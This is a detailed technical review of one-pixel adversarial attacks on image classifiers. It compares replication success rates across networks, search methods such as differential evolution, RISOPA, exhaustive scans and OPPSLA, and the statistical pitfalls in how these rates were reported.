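| LeNet | 74.9% | 63% | 53–72% | 92% | 93% | 34.4% | 64.4% |
| Pure convolutional | 88.8% | 13% | 8–21% | 58% | 63% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Network in Network | 90.8% | 34% | 25–44% | 73% | 73% | 10.0% | 24.4% |
| ResNet | 92.3% | 34% | 25–44% | 79% | 79% | 14.4% | 21.1% |
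| DenseNet | 94.7% | 31% | 23–41% | 71% | 69% | 4.4% | 23.3% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.3% | 19% | 13–28% | 58% | 65% | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| CapsNet | 79.8% | 19% | 13–28% | 39% | 36% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

With 100 images, the sampling error is up to ten percentage points either way. LeNet was clearly the easiest to fool, but the figures for Network in Network (NiN), ResNet and DenseNet are too close to rank, as are those for the three networks below 20%.

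The targeted rates are even less certain. All are multiples of 1/90, so Kondratyuk probably attacked ten images nine times each. Wide ResNet's 1.1% would then be a single success. Some images are much easier to attack than others, so 90 attacks on ten images give a less reliable rate than 90 attacks on different images would.

The non-targeted success rate more than doubled on every network except LeNet when the attack changed three pixels instead of one. On the Kaggle images, the same change had raised AllConv's rate by only about a quarter.

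Changing five pixels instead of three added little to the attack's success rate, which fell slightly on DenseNet and CapsNet. An attacker allowed to change five pixels can leave two of them as they were, so the share of images on which the network can be fooled cannot fall. The search probably became less effective because it had to set 25 numbers instead of 15 with the same number of queries.

### Like with like

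NiN allows the most direct comparison with the original work. Kondratyuk's 34% is almost the same as the 35.2% that Su and colleagues obtained on the original test set, but less than half their February 2018 rate of 72.85% on the Kaggle images.

In 2018 this looked like a failed replication, because the paper reported only the higher rates and said they came from the CIFAR-10 test dataset. Kondratyuk posted a request for help replicating the paper's results, and Ecosyste.ms' *Hyperparticle/one-pixel-attack-keras issues and pull requests* still lists the request as open more than six years later. The authors' experiment on the original test set has since removed most of the discrepancy.

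The agreement between the two figures is less exact than it looks. Kondratyuk's network was more accurate than the authors' copy, and it is unclear from the project's description whether the 100 images included any the network mislabelled before the attack. If such images counted as successes, the success rate on correctly labelled images could be as low as 27%. Sampling error could still explain the gap between 27% and 35.2%.

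### Kotyan and Vargas's robustness tests

In *Adversarial robustness assessment*, Kotyan and Vargas (2022) tested seven architectures and three defences on CIFAR-10. Their study is not fully independent, because Vargas also co-wrote the one-pixel paper.

They first compared two searches on 100 images. One was differential evolution (DE) with the original budget of 400 candidates and 100 generations. The other was CMA-ES, which draws new candidates from a bell curve and reshapes the curve around the better ones. When changing one pixel, DE succeeded against ResNet on 24% of the images and CMA-ES on 12%. Against CapsNet, the rates were 21% and 20%.

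Kotyan and Vargas nevertheless chose CMA-ES for their main experiment, because it did much better in a second kind of attack, which shifts every pixel slightly. Their main one-pixel rates may therefore be lower than DE would have produced:

| Network | Accuracy | One-pixel success, main sample | One-pixel success, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 73.6% | 58% | 61% |
| CapsNet | 79.0% | 21% | 29% |
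| AllConv | 88.5% | 11% | 24% |
| NiN | 90.9% | 18% | 28% |
| ResNet | 92.7% | 12% | 29% |
| DenseNet | 94.5% | 9% | 20% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.1% | 11% | 20% |

The last column comes from a later table in the same article, for which Kotyan and Vargas attacked a different set of images. They write that the results "may differ slightly" for this reason, but the average over the seven networks rose from 20% to 30%, and ResNet's rate more than doubled, a gap of about three standard errors.

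If every network was tested on the same images, a set that was easier to attack could have raised all seven rates together. An unreported change in the search could also have raised them. Either way, a one-pixel rate from a single set of 100 images can easily be ten points too high or too low.

The defences did not help against the one-pixel attack. Kotyan and Vargas applied each of them to a ResNet. Without a defence, the attack's success rate was 12% in the main sample. It was 22% with adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, and 16% and 17% with two methods that smooth or simplify the picture. These increases could be due to chance.

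Adversarial training did protect against small changes across the whole picture. When the attacker could shift every colour value by at most one step out of 255, the attack succeeded 33% of the time on the ordinary ResNet and 3% on the defended one. The training had used attacks of that type, and Kotyan and Vargas conclude that training a network against one kind of change does not protect it against another.

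In their second sample, shifting every value by at most one step, which no viewer would notice, changed the label of 43% of images on ResNet, compared with 29% for the one-pixel attack. The one-step shift was also more successful than the one-pixel attack on DenseNet and Wide ResNet, but less successful on the other four networks.

### A replication on 1,000 correctly labelled photographs

The largest of these replications avoids both the small samples and the doubt about mislabelled images. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, drew 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set that the network had labelled correctly. They ran the one-pixel attack ten times on each photograph and counted a success if any run changed the label. For targeted attacks they used 500 photographs and all nine wrong classes:

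| Network | Accuracy | Non-targeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| NiN | 91.5% | 32.0% | 5.7% |
| VGG16 | 86.0% | 58.4% | 12.9% |

The 32% success rate against NiN is again close to the 35.2% that Su and colleagues reported. The rate against VGG16 does not match theirs, which was only 31.4% on the original test photographs.

VGG16's higher rate more likely comes from differences in training or design details between the two copies of the network than from pooling ten runs. The same pooling did not raise NiN's rate above the original paper's figure, and the runs tended to find the same places. After ten runs, Zhao and colleagues had found an average of only 1.3 to 2.7 different working pixels per vulnerable photograph, depending on the network.

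Zhao and colleagues also modified DE to lower the fitness of candidates that crowd together, which makes the search cover more of the picture. A single run of this version succeeded on 28.4%, 32.6% and 60.2% of the photographs, only slightly more than ten runs of ordinary DE did. This suggests that ordinary DE, given enough runs, succeeds on most of the photographs on which this kind of search can succeed.

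They also attacked 500 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs. With four runs pooled, the attack succeeded on 10.4% of them against AlexNet and 10.6% against the much more accurate ResNet50.

### Accuracy, size and architecture

Accuracy is a poor guide to how easily one pixel fools a network. LeNet and CapsNet have similar accuracy, but the attack succeeded two to three times as often on LeNet in both studies that tested them. Among Kondratyuk's six networks other than LeNet, there is no clear trend between accuracy and the attack's success rate. The rates were 19% and 13% for the two least accurate, CapsNet and the pure convolutional network, and above 30% for three of the other four.

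The number of weights fits Kondratyuk's results better. The attack succeeded most often on LeNet, by far the smallest network. Its success rate was 31% to 34% on the three networks with between 470,000 and 970,000 weights, and 13% to 19% on the three with more than a million. But the pattern does not hold elsewhere, since Zhao and colleagues fooled VGG16, which has about 15 million weights, on more than half of the photographs.

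The one-pixel figures don't support the claim in Morshed and colleagues' review that skip connections make deep residual and dense networks partly resilient. Kondratyuk's lowest rate was for the pure convolutional network, which has no skip connections, and AllConv did about as well as ResNet and DenseNet in both of Kotyan and Vargas's samples.

Results for a network of the same name vary widely across studies:

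| Network | Su and colleagues, original test set | Hyperparticle | Kotyan and Vargas, both samples | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 35.2% | 34% | 18%, 28% | 32.0% |
| VGG16 | 31.4% | – | – | 58.4% |
| ResNet | – | 34% | 12%, 29% | 27.2% |
| DenseNet | – | 31% | 9%, 20% | – |

The ResNets differ in size, but the spread within a row is often as large as the spread between rows. To compare architectures, a researcher would need to train several copies of each and attack them all on the same photographs.

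In more than one replication, LeNet was much easier to fool than the other networks, and CapsNet was better at resisting attacks on several pixels. Kondratyuk described CapsNet as more resilient to the one-pixel attack than all the other networks, which is wrong for one pixel, since it tied with Wide ResNet and did worse than the pure convolutional network. With five pixels, the attack's success rate was 36% on CapsNet and at least 63% on every other network. Kotyan and Vargas changed ten pixels and succeeded on 57% of images for CapsNet, compared with 77% to 99% for the other undefended networks.

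### "One-pixel" baselines with five pixels or 110 queries

Researchers who propose a new attack often compare it with the one-pixel attack. The success rates they report for the one-pixel attack range from very low to very high, and much of the variation comes from the settings they chose.

Ponponi and colleagues include a baseline called "OnePixel" in their tests on CIFAR-10, but it changed five pixels in each photograph. It succeeded on 64.7% of correctly labelled photographs with a ResNet and 84.5% with VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16. These rates therefore don't show how often changing a single pixel would fool either network.

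They based this baseline on Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks for PyTorch, another software library for neural networks. Its version of the one-pixel attack changes one pixel by default, but it uses only 10 candidates and 10 steps. The starting population takes 10 queries and each step takes 10 more, for a total of 110:

| Version of the attack | Pixels | Candidates | Generations | Most queries |
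|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, third version | 1 | 400 | 100 | 40,400 |
| Hyperparticle | 1 | 400 | 75 | 30,400 |
| Ponponi and colleagues | 5 | 100 | 50 | 5,100 |
| Torchattacks, default settings | 1 | 10 | 10 | 110 |

The default search makes 110 queries, about 1/367 as many as the original attack. Its starting candidates cover at most ten of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph. A network that withstands these queries may still have many pixels where a change would alter its label, so a low success rate with these settings is weak evidence that the network is robust.

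The number of queries matters with five pixels too. Ponponi and colleagues reached 64.7% on a ResNet, well below the 79% that Kondratyuk obtained with about six times as many queries, though the networks and images also differed.

The library leaves the choice of images to the user. It counts a non-targeted attack as successful as soon as the network's label differs from the one the user supplied. A user who supplies the correct labels but forgets to remove the photographs that the network already misclassifies will therefore report too high a success rate, which can hide the effect of the small query budget.

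Other researchers have run DE with different software. For example, *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) describes a rerun on ImageNet with the Nevergrad package. A baseline is comparable with the original only if its authors state the number of pixels, the query limit and how they treated mislabelled images.

### Tests on transformers

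Almost all of this evidence concerns convolutional networks. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, tested three small transformers along with ResNet18 and VGG16. They used the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, including any that a network had mislabelled, and counted every change from the network's original label as a success. Each attack could run for up to 900 seconds.

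They compared DE with a tool that runs the network on an image and records the comparisons made during its internal calculations, such as which of two numbers is larger. The tool then uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, to find an input that would reverse one of those comparisons. It runs the original network on the new input to check whether the label has changed.

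| Network | Weights | DE | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one layer | 395,609 | 4% | 46% |
| Transformer, two layers | 396,769 | 8% | 54% |
| Transformer, eight blocks | 108,262 | 9% | 40% |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21% | 85% |
| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33% | 75% |

DE fooled the transformers much less often than the convolutional networks, although the transformers are far smaller, which is further evidence against a simple link between size and vulnerability. But the solver fooled the transformers on 40% to 54% of the images, so DE's low success rates do not show that the transformers are robust.

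The gap between the two searches on ResNet18, 21% for DE and 85% for the solver, is also surprising. Zhao and colleagues had found success rates close to DE's, 27% and 28%, with two versions of DE on their own ResNet18. If the solver's rate held for other copies of the network, DE would be missing most of the images whose classification one pixel can change, and the rates in every replication would be far too low.

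These results call for caution because Hong and colleagues do not report how accurately their networks labelled the unaltered images. The solver could also choose any number between 0 and 1 for the altered value, while an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels, so some successful attacks might fail once the image is saved.

The solver changed only one input value, which it had selected beforehand, so anyone with the network could check the result by trying all 256 levels of that value in 256 queries. Hong and colleagues tried random values at the selected pixel on the two-layer transformer, and these succeeded in only 1% to 5% of tests. So either the values that work are rare, or the random test made too few attempts per image to find them.

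These transformers also differ from those in common use. The one-layer model treats each of the 1,024 pixels as a separate unit instead of grouping them into patches. Hong and colleagues state that their models are not full-scale vision transformers and leave full-scale ones to future work.

In a related experiment, *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) did use a vision transformer with high accuracy on CIFAR-10. It tests a method that follows the gradient but changes very few input values. After one step, the method changed a single value by at most 64 of 255 levels, and the network still labelled 97.2% of the images correctly. After ten steps, it changed an average of 2.8 values, and accuracy was 92.1%.

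This attack was much weaker than changing one pixel freely. It altered one colour value instead of three, limited the size of the change, and did not search for the best position. The network's input also had 150,528 values, the number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, so each value was a far smaller share of the input than in a 32 by 32 photograph.

Morshed and colleagues noted a lack of standardised tests for vision transformers. Swin, a widely used variant, and the image-processing part of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, also lack them. The group warns against taking this gap as a sign that newer networks are more robust or more vulnerable. On Kondratyuk's project page, a user's request for a test on vision transformers had been open for almost three years when Ecosyste.ms listed it.

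## Finding single pixels without differential evolution

Researchers searched for single vulnerable pixels before they used differential evolution (DE) to find them. In December 2016, ten months before the one-pixel paper, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan picked pixels at random in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* and counted how often changing one made a network mislabel the picture. Later researchers tried every pixel in turn, or ranked the pixels before choosing colours. Their results help show how much of the attack's success depends on DE.

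### Random pixels in 2016

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan call a pixel critical if some change to that pixel alone makes the network mislabel the image. Their experiments tested a narrower condition, because they tried only one new colour per pixel at a time. To make that colour, they replaced the pixel's positive colour values with p and its negative values with −p, where the number p set the colour's strength.

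Values can be negative because networks usually receive rescaled images. A common method subtracts the dataset's average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, which puts CIFAR-10 values between about −2 and 2.

The researchers drew 1,000 test images from each of four datasets and counted only those that the network had labelled correctly. They ran half as many trials on each image as it had pixels, or 512 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Pixels could repeat, so 512 trials covered only about 400 of the 1,024 pixels. If an image had just one critical pixel, the trials had a 39% chance of hitting it.

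With p = 1, changing one pixel changed the predicted class from automobile to truck in one case and from cat to dog in another. Critical pixels were more common at larger values of p, and at p = 100 almost 80% of the pixels tried on CIFAR-10 were critical.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found fewer critical pixels on MNIST and on STL10, a set of 96 by 96 photographs, than on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, another set of digit images. They suggest that one pixel matters less in the larger STL10 pictures, and that most MNIST pixels belong to the background. Their rule for choosing colours may also have contributed on MNIST. A black background pixel is darker than average, so its rescaled value is negative. The rule kept that value negative, so the trials could never turn the pixel white.

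On ImageNet, they changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image, and tried up to 5,000 sets per image. The pattern was similar, and stronger changes made critical sets more common.

The main drawback, as the researchers acknowledged, is that many of the new values were not legal colours. With the common rescaling, p = 100 is about fifty times the largest value a real pixel can have. No image file can store such a pixel, so the 80% figure does not measure how often a legal colour would work. Even p = 5 is out of range. Only the trials with p = 1 come close to the one-pixel attack, and in those the researchers tried a single, fairly moderate colour at each position.

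Random trials do have one advantage over DE, which is that an attacker who sees only the labels can run them.

### From one pixel to about thirty

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan developed a local search to keep the colours valid, and Su and colleagues later used it for comparison. The search first tests a strong change at each of a random tenth of the pixels. It then alters the five pixels whose changes most reduced the probability of the true class, this time with valid values, and looks for the next five near those. It stops when the label changes or after 150 rounds.

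On CIFAR-10, the local search changed an average of about 33 pixels on Network in Network (NiN), or about seven rounds of five. The first round takes about 100 queries and each later one at most about 500, so an average success would need no more than roughly 3,100 queries. This is far fewer than the 12,400 DE needed on the same type of network, but the local search could change many more pixels. It also changed five pixels before it first checked the label, so its results do not show how many images needed only one.

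The success rates that Su and colleagues quote for the local search, 97.89% and 97.98%, are slightly too high. They are the networks' total error rates after the attack, so they include photographs that the networks had already mislabelled. Among photographs that each network had labelled correctly, the search succeeded on about 97.5%.

### Whether the 2016 trials were systematic

Su and colleagues credit Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with the only earlier work that mentioned changing a label with one pixel, but say the pair "neither measured systematically the effectiveness of the attack" nor obtained quantitative results.

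This is unfair to the 2016 preprint. It tested two types of network on four datasets at four strengths, and plotted the share of pixels that were critical and the share of images with at least one critical pixel. It also left out photographs the network had mislabelled, whereas Su and colleagues included them in their main experiment.

The criticism better fits the shorter 2017 version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, which presents the local search but omits the single-pixel trials and the definition of a critical pixel. Su and colleagues cite only this version, which may explain their criticism.

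They still had a reason to repeat the measurement, because the 2016 trials tested at most one legal colour per pixel. Nobody had yet measured how often an attacker would succeed if they could choose any legal colour.

### Random guessing as a baseline

Su and colleagues also tested random guessing themselves, to see whether DE was worth using. Their random search picked a random pixel and a random colour, again and again, and succeeded if any of these changes altered the label. They ran it on the Kaggle photographs:

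| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE, success rate | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Random search, success rate | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| DE, average confidence | 79.40% | 75.02% | 65.25% |
| Random search, average confidence | 87.73% | 75.83% | 59.90% |

DE succeeded more often than random search on all three networks. Random search achieved nearly three quarters of DE's success rate on AllConv, but only a quarter of it on VGG16. Random search had higher confidence on AllConv, but it kept the most confident of all its results, while DE could stop early. It also probably succeeded mainly on the easiest photographs, so its higher confidence doesn't show that it found better pixels than DE in the same photographs.

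How much this result shows about DE depends on the number of random guesses, and Su and colleagues give two incompatible figures. They write that the random search "repeats 100 times" for each photograph, and then that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. Counting 400 parents and 400 children in each of 100 generations gives the larger figure, although DE does not need to query the parents again.

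The two figures lead to very different conclusions:

| | 100 guesses | 80,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses per pixel of the photograph | 0.1 | 78 |
| Share of all one-pixel changes that must work for an even chance of success | 0.69% | 0.0009% |
| The same share in terms of pixels | Every colour at seven pixels | 0.9% of the colours at one pixel |
| DE's largest total budget, compared with the random search | 3,600 times as large | 4.5 times as large |

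The last row takes into account DE's nine targeted runs on each photograph, which together could use about 360,000 queries. The two methods therefore do not have equal query budgets in either figure.

Su and colleagues conclude from the random search that vulnerable pixels are "quite common" on AllConv and NiN. This would follow if the search made 100 guesses per photograph, because a search that tries fewer than a tenth of the pixels, in one colour each, can succeed on half of the photographs only if many one-pixel changes fool the network. It wouldn't follow from 80,000 guesses, which would probably be enough to succeed on a photograph with only one vulnerable pixel.

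The VGG16 result suggests that the smaller figure is right. DE succeeded there on about half of the photographs where random search would have failed. If random search had tried 78 colours at every pixel of those photographs, it could have failed on most of them only if the working colours filled less than 1% of the range at a single pixel. DE would also have had trouble finding such a small target in an average of 20,000 queries.

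But the figure of 100 guesses is hard to reconcile with DE's query counts. Each DE run begins with 400 random candidates, so if 100 random guesses were enough for half of the AllConv photographs, at least a quarter of the successful targeted runs should have ended almost at once. The other successful runs would then have needed about 22,000 queries each to bring the average up to the reported 16,000. That would be possible but odd, since a run could use 40,000.

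Su and colleagues could have avoided the problem by reporting how many DE runs succeeded before producing any children. The same experiment would then have measured both how often 400 random guesses succeed and how much the later generations added.

### Trying every pixel and every grey value

On MNIST, a computer can try every possible one-pixel change, so the result doesn't depend on chance. Nam and Kil (2023), in *AESOP*, did this for all 10,000 test images and three convolutional networks. They replaced each of the 784 pixels with each of the 256 grey values, which takes 200,704 queries per image and about two billion per network.

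| Network | Error rate on unaltered images | Images whose label one pixel could change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten layers with 3 by 3 filters | 0.22% | 2.16% |
| Five layers with 5 by 5 filters | 0.27% | 1.02% |
| Four layers with 7 by 7 filters | 0.33% | 0.96% |

The most accurate network was also the easiest to fool. It mislabelled only 22 of the unaltered images, but changing a single pixel could change its label for 216. Nam and Kil compared each new label with the network's earlier one, so the 216 may include some or all of the 22 it had already mislabelled. One pixel could therefore make the network mislabel at least 194 digits that it had first labelled correctly.

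These rates are exact for the three networks. For almost 98% of the images, no grey value at any position would have changed the most vulnerable network's label. The rates are far lower than most of those on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits are much easier to classify, so few are likely to be near a decision boundary.

The vulnerable pixels tended to be next to each other. Of the 3,949 that Nam and Kil analysed, only 5.5% had no vulnerable neighbour above, below or to the side. The grey values that worked also came in runs, and about 95% of the vulnerable pixels had a run of at least ten consecutive values. Nam and Kil attribute the clusters of pixels to convolutional filters, which combine neighbouring values, and the runs of grey values to a threshold that the new value has to pass. The outermost ring of pixels makes up 14% of an MNIST image but contained only 1.8% of the vulnerable pixels.

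A coarser scan can therefore find most of the vulnerable images. Nam and Kil's AESOP tool, short for Adjustable Exhaustive Search for One-Pixel attacks, lets the user skip rows, columns, grey values and the edge of the picture. On the most vulnerable network, it gave these results:

| Positions tried | Grey values tried | Queries per image, approximately | Vulnerable images found | Seconds per image |
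|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 200,700 | 216 | 18.3 |
| All | Every 5th | 40,800 | 216 | 3.74 |
| All but the outermost ring | Every 10th | 17,600 | 214 | 1.69 |
| Half of the rest | Every 10th | 8,800 | 193 | 0.85 |
| A quarter of the rest | Every 10th | 4,400 | 167 | 0.49 |
| A quarter of the rest | Every 15th | 3,000 | 167 | 0.32 |

Skipping grey values made the search miss almost no vulnerable images, far fewer than skipping positions did. Trying every fifth value found all the vulnerable images on the other two networks as well. Trying only every second row and column missed 23 of the 102 on one of them and 18 of the 96 on the other.

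Nam and Kil had expected a smaller loss from skipping positions. They calculated that a grid of every second row and column would catch 94.5% of the attacks, because that share of vulnerable pixels had a vulnerable neighbour. But if two neighbours are in the same skipped row, the grid misses both. The calculation also counts pixels rather than images, so it gives more weight to an image with dozens of vulnerable pixels than to one with only two, which the grid can easily miss.

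Nam and Kil say that existing searches overlook some attacks, but they compared AESOP only with their own full scan, so their experiment doesn't show how many vulnerable images DE would have missed. Running DE on the 216 vulnerable images would have given its exact failure rate, which is very hard to obtain on colour photographs.

### Ranking the pixels before choosing colours

In 2024 the same two researchers and four colleagues published RISOPA, a one-pixel search on CIFAR-10 photographs. It finds the pixel's position and colour in separate steps, whereas DE searches for both at once.

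RISOPA first ranks the positions by changing one pixel at a time. It sets each of the pixel's colour values to 255 if the value is below 128 and to 0 otherwise. The pixels whose changes most increase the probability of the target class rank highest. This takes one query per pixel, or 1,024 in all.

It then adjusts the three colour values of each of the top 30 pixels, following the slope of the target's probability for up to 50 steps. Someone without the network's weights would have to estimate the slope by making small changes to red, green and blue, which takes about three extra queries per step. Even then, a full search for one target would need only about 7,000 queries, compared with 40,400 for DE.

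Following the slope works well only if the probability rises fairly smoothly towards its highest point. To check this, the researchers plotted how the probability changed with the colour of promising pixels. In the example they present, a ResNet classifying a photograph of a bird, each plot had fewer than ten local peaks, all shallow. This weakens one argument for DE, which Su and colleagues chose partly because it is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

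The researchers compared RISOPA with DE and with OPA2D, a method from 2021 that also ranks the pixels first but uses DE to choose the colours. Each test used 100 photographs that the network had labelled correctly. The times below are for the version of RISOPA that, like their DE search, looks for the highest confidence:

| Network | DE, success | OPA2D, success | RISOPA, success | DE, seconds | RISOPA, seconds |
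|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 64% | 65% | 65% | 37.1 | 6.1 |
| Pure convolutional | 20% | 19% | 19% | 49.6 | 8.9 |
| Network in Network | 30% | 29% | 29% | 53.4 | 9.3 |
| ResNet | 32% | 32% | 32% | 62.4 | 10.2 |
| DenseNet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 112.8 | 27.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 25% | 25% | 26% | 63.9 | 17.1 |

RISOPA took about a fifth of DE's time overall, and their success rates never differed by more than one percentage point. Another version of RISOPA, which stops at the first success, took 0.5 to 2.3 seconds. Its advantage over DE is harder to judge because the researchers did not let DE stop early in the same way.

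The similar success rates are also evidence that DE did not often miss vulnerable photographs, since a search that works differently should have found some of those it missed. This evidence is limited because all three methods move towards higher probabilities, and two of them rank the pixels by their response to an extreme colour. They are unlikely to find a colour that works only within a very narrow range, with no rise in probability leading up to it. The constraint solver that Hong and colleagues tested does not depend on such a rise, and it succeeded far more often than DE.

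### Eight extreme colours at every position

A simpler search would try only the eight colours in which red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta). Trying each at all 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 queries. DE used more on all three CIFAR-10 networks, averaging 12,400 to 20,000 queries per successful targeted run.

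A scan saves even more queries when the attacker wants to know which wrong labels are possible. Each query returns the probabilities of all ten classes, so one scan tests all nine targets, while Su and colleagues ran DE separately for each. A scan also needs only the predicted label, and its result does not depend on a random starting population.

Which vulnerable pixels the scan misses depends on how the network responds to colours between the extremes. Suppose that, at a given pixel, every class's logit rose or fell in a straight line as red, green or blue increased. Each wrong class's lead over the correct one would then be greatest at one of the eight extreme colours, so if any colour at that pixel could change the label, one of those eight would too, and the scan would find it.

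Real networks are not linear, so a wrong class can have its largest lead at an intermediate colour. The scan fails if only such a colour, like a mid-grey or a particular shade of orange, changes the label. Nam and Kil's explanation for their runs of grey values suggests this is uncommon on MNIST, because once a grey value passes a threshold, every value from there to black or white should also work. Colour photographs may behave differently, since random values rarely worked at the pixels Hong and colleagues had selected for their solver.

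An attacker could also check some intermediate colours. Adding a middle level to each channel gives 27 colours and 27,648 queries, still fewer than the 40,400 of a full DE run. Comparing this scan with the eight-colour one on the same photographs would show how often the added colours succeed where the original eight fail.

Such a scan also ignores how visible the change is. Someone who wants to hide the attack might choose a duller colour that only just changes the label, or spread the change over several pixels where the picture already varies a lot. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) spreads the change in this way and reports success rates of 50% to 70% on standard networks.

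On larger images, the scan no longer needs fewer queries than DE. A 227 by 227 ImageNet photograph would need about 412,000 queries, ten times the most that Su and colleagues allowed DE. Skipping every second row and column would cut the number to about 104,000, but on MNIST that kind of shortcut missed many vulnerable images.

### A search program made to save queries

Someone attacking a classifier over the internet may be limited to a few thousand queries, too few for either DE or a full scan. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, try to reduce the number of queries needed by working out in advance which pixels to test first.

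The tool OPPSLA starts with a sketch, which is a search program with some of its conditions left blank, and fills in those conditions for a particular classifier. The finished program then tests one-pixel changes until one succeeds, using the conditions to try promising ones sooner. DE, in contrast, starts from scratch on each new photograph.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested OPPSLA on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They report that its success rate matched the state of the art, often with about a tenth of the queries that existing attacks needed. A tenth of DE's averages on CIFAR-10 would be roughly 1,200 to 2,000 queries, which could fit within a limit of a few thousand.

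Preparing the program also takes queries, so the total number saved depends on how many photographs the attacker uses it on. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen found that programs made for one classifier also worked on others. An attacker could therefore prepare a program on a private network, where only computing time limits the number of queries, and use the limited queries to the target only for the attack itself.

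### What differential evolution added

RISOPA's results suggest that the one-pixel attack does not depend on DE. Su and colleagues' more lasting contribution was to restrict the search to legal colours and measure how often it succeeded, which the 2016 trials had not done.

DE becomes more useful when an attacker may change several pixels. Even with only the eight extreme colours, a CIFAR-10 photograph allows 8,192 one-pixel changes, about 34 million two-pixel changes and about 3 × 10¹⁷ five-pixel changes. The five-pixel set is too large to scan, but DE can search it by evolving 25 numbers instead of the five used for one pixel. DE can also start on a large photograph without first testing every position, although it is then more likely to miss a vulnerable pixel.

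RISOPA and OPPSLA, like DE, give only a lower bound on how many photographs are vulnerable. More queries can raise this bound, but they cannot show that the remaining photographs are safe unless they cover every possible one-pixel change.

Testing every one-pixel change is practical for an MNIST digit but not for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Nam and Kil's computer made about 11,000 queries per second, and at that speed, testing all 17 billion one-pixel changes to one CIFAR-10 photograph would take 18 days. Verification avoids testing each change separately by calculating how a network's outputs can vary over ranges of pixel values, so it can prove that no change within a limit alters the label. At SPLASH 2023, a conference on programming and software, Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented a verifier for attacks that change only a few pixels. Each proof applies to one image on one network,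 so finding the true success rate of a one-pixel attack would still require a separate proof for every photograph on which the search had failed.

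## Why one pixel can change the label

Differential evolution (DE) usually changed the pixel's colour a lot, which the L0 constraint allows. In the final version of their paper, Su and colleagues report that successful changes averaged 123 to 145 of the 255 possible steps per colour channel on the three CIFAR-10 networks, and 158 on AlexNet. Researchers have measured the change and traced its path through a network, but their explanations of why it alters some labels and not others are more tentative.

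### How small the change is

The table compares the average one-pixel change on CIFAR-10 with shifts of a few steps at all 1,024 pixels. The straight-line distances for one pixel assume that the pixel's three channels change equally.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 photograph | Total change, in steps | Straight-line distance (L2) | Largest change to one value (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 123 steps per channel | 369 | 213 | 123 |
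| One pixel, 145 steps per channel | 435 | 251 | 145 |
| Every pixel, 1 step per channel | 3,072 | 55 | 1 |
| Every pixel, 2 steps per channel | 6,144 | 111 | 2 |
| Every pixel, 4 steps per channel | 12,288 | 222 | 4 |

In total, the one-pixel change is about an eighth to a seventh as large as shifting every pixel by one step, which no viewer would notice. In straight-line distance, it is as large as shifting every pixel by about four steps. The change is small in total and in the share of the picture it affects, but not in how much it alters the pixel itself.

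In their robustness tests, Kotyan and Vargas write that shifting every value by at most one step takes only about 12% of the one-pixel attack's perturbation. Their table gives average L2 distances of 39 for the one-step shifts and 172 to 192 for the one-pixel attack, so the share is about a fifth. When the changes are added up, however, the one-pixel attack changes the image less. If no value moves by more than one step, an L2 distance of 39 requires at least 1,500 steps in total, whereas a distance of 192 within one pixel allows at most about 330.

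An average change of 123 to 145 steps per channel is more than random recolouring would produce, since two random levels between 0 and 255 differ by 85 on average. Setting each channel to 0 or 255 at random would change it by 127.5 on average, whatever its original value, so the successful colours were probably often close to these extremes. But the fitness function did not reward smaller changes, so the averages don't show how large a change was needed.

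Whether people notice the pixel depends mostly on its contrast with its neighbours and on how large the picture appears. A bright yellow pixel on a plain dark background stands out in an enlarged CIFAR-10 photograph, but the same pixel may be hard to spot in a thumbnail or against a busy texture. In October 2017 Su and colleagues wrote that people could hardly recognise such changes in practice. They did not test this claim with viewers, and the caption to their own dog photograph contradicts it.

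No single measure of the total change to a picture can determine whether a person will still recognise the object. Kotyan and Vargas made a picture unrecognisable with a change whose L2 distance was 356. They compare this with a maximum of 765 for one pixel, but 765 is the sum of 255-step changes in three colour channels, and the maximum L2 distance is 442. Their point still holds, because a one-pixel change can have an L2 distance above 356 and leave a dog recognisable, with only a speck on it.

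### Moving an image along a few axes

Changing one pixel moves a CIFAR-10 photograph along at most three of the 3,072 axes of image space. If the label changes, a decision boundary must lie on the straight line between the two images. The attack's success alone does not show where, but an attacker could find the place by fading the new colour back towards the old one until the original label returned.

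The boundary may also be much closer in some other direction. If the boundary is flat and every colour value influences the label equally, the shortest route changes all the values a little, and a route through one pixel is 32 times as long. If an average successful pixel just reaches the boundary at a distance of 213 to 251, the shortest route is then about 7 to 8, which changes each value by roughly an eighth of a step. If a few pixels have much more influence than the rest, the shortest route is longer than that. One-pixel success therefore fits Su's suggestion that many images lie close to a boundary, but it doesn't measure how close.

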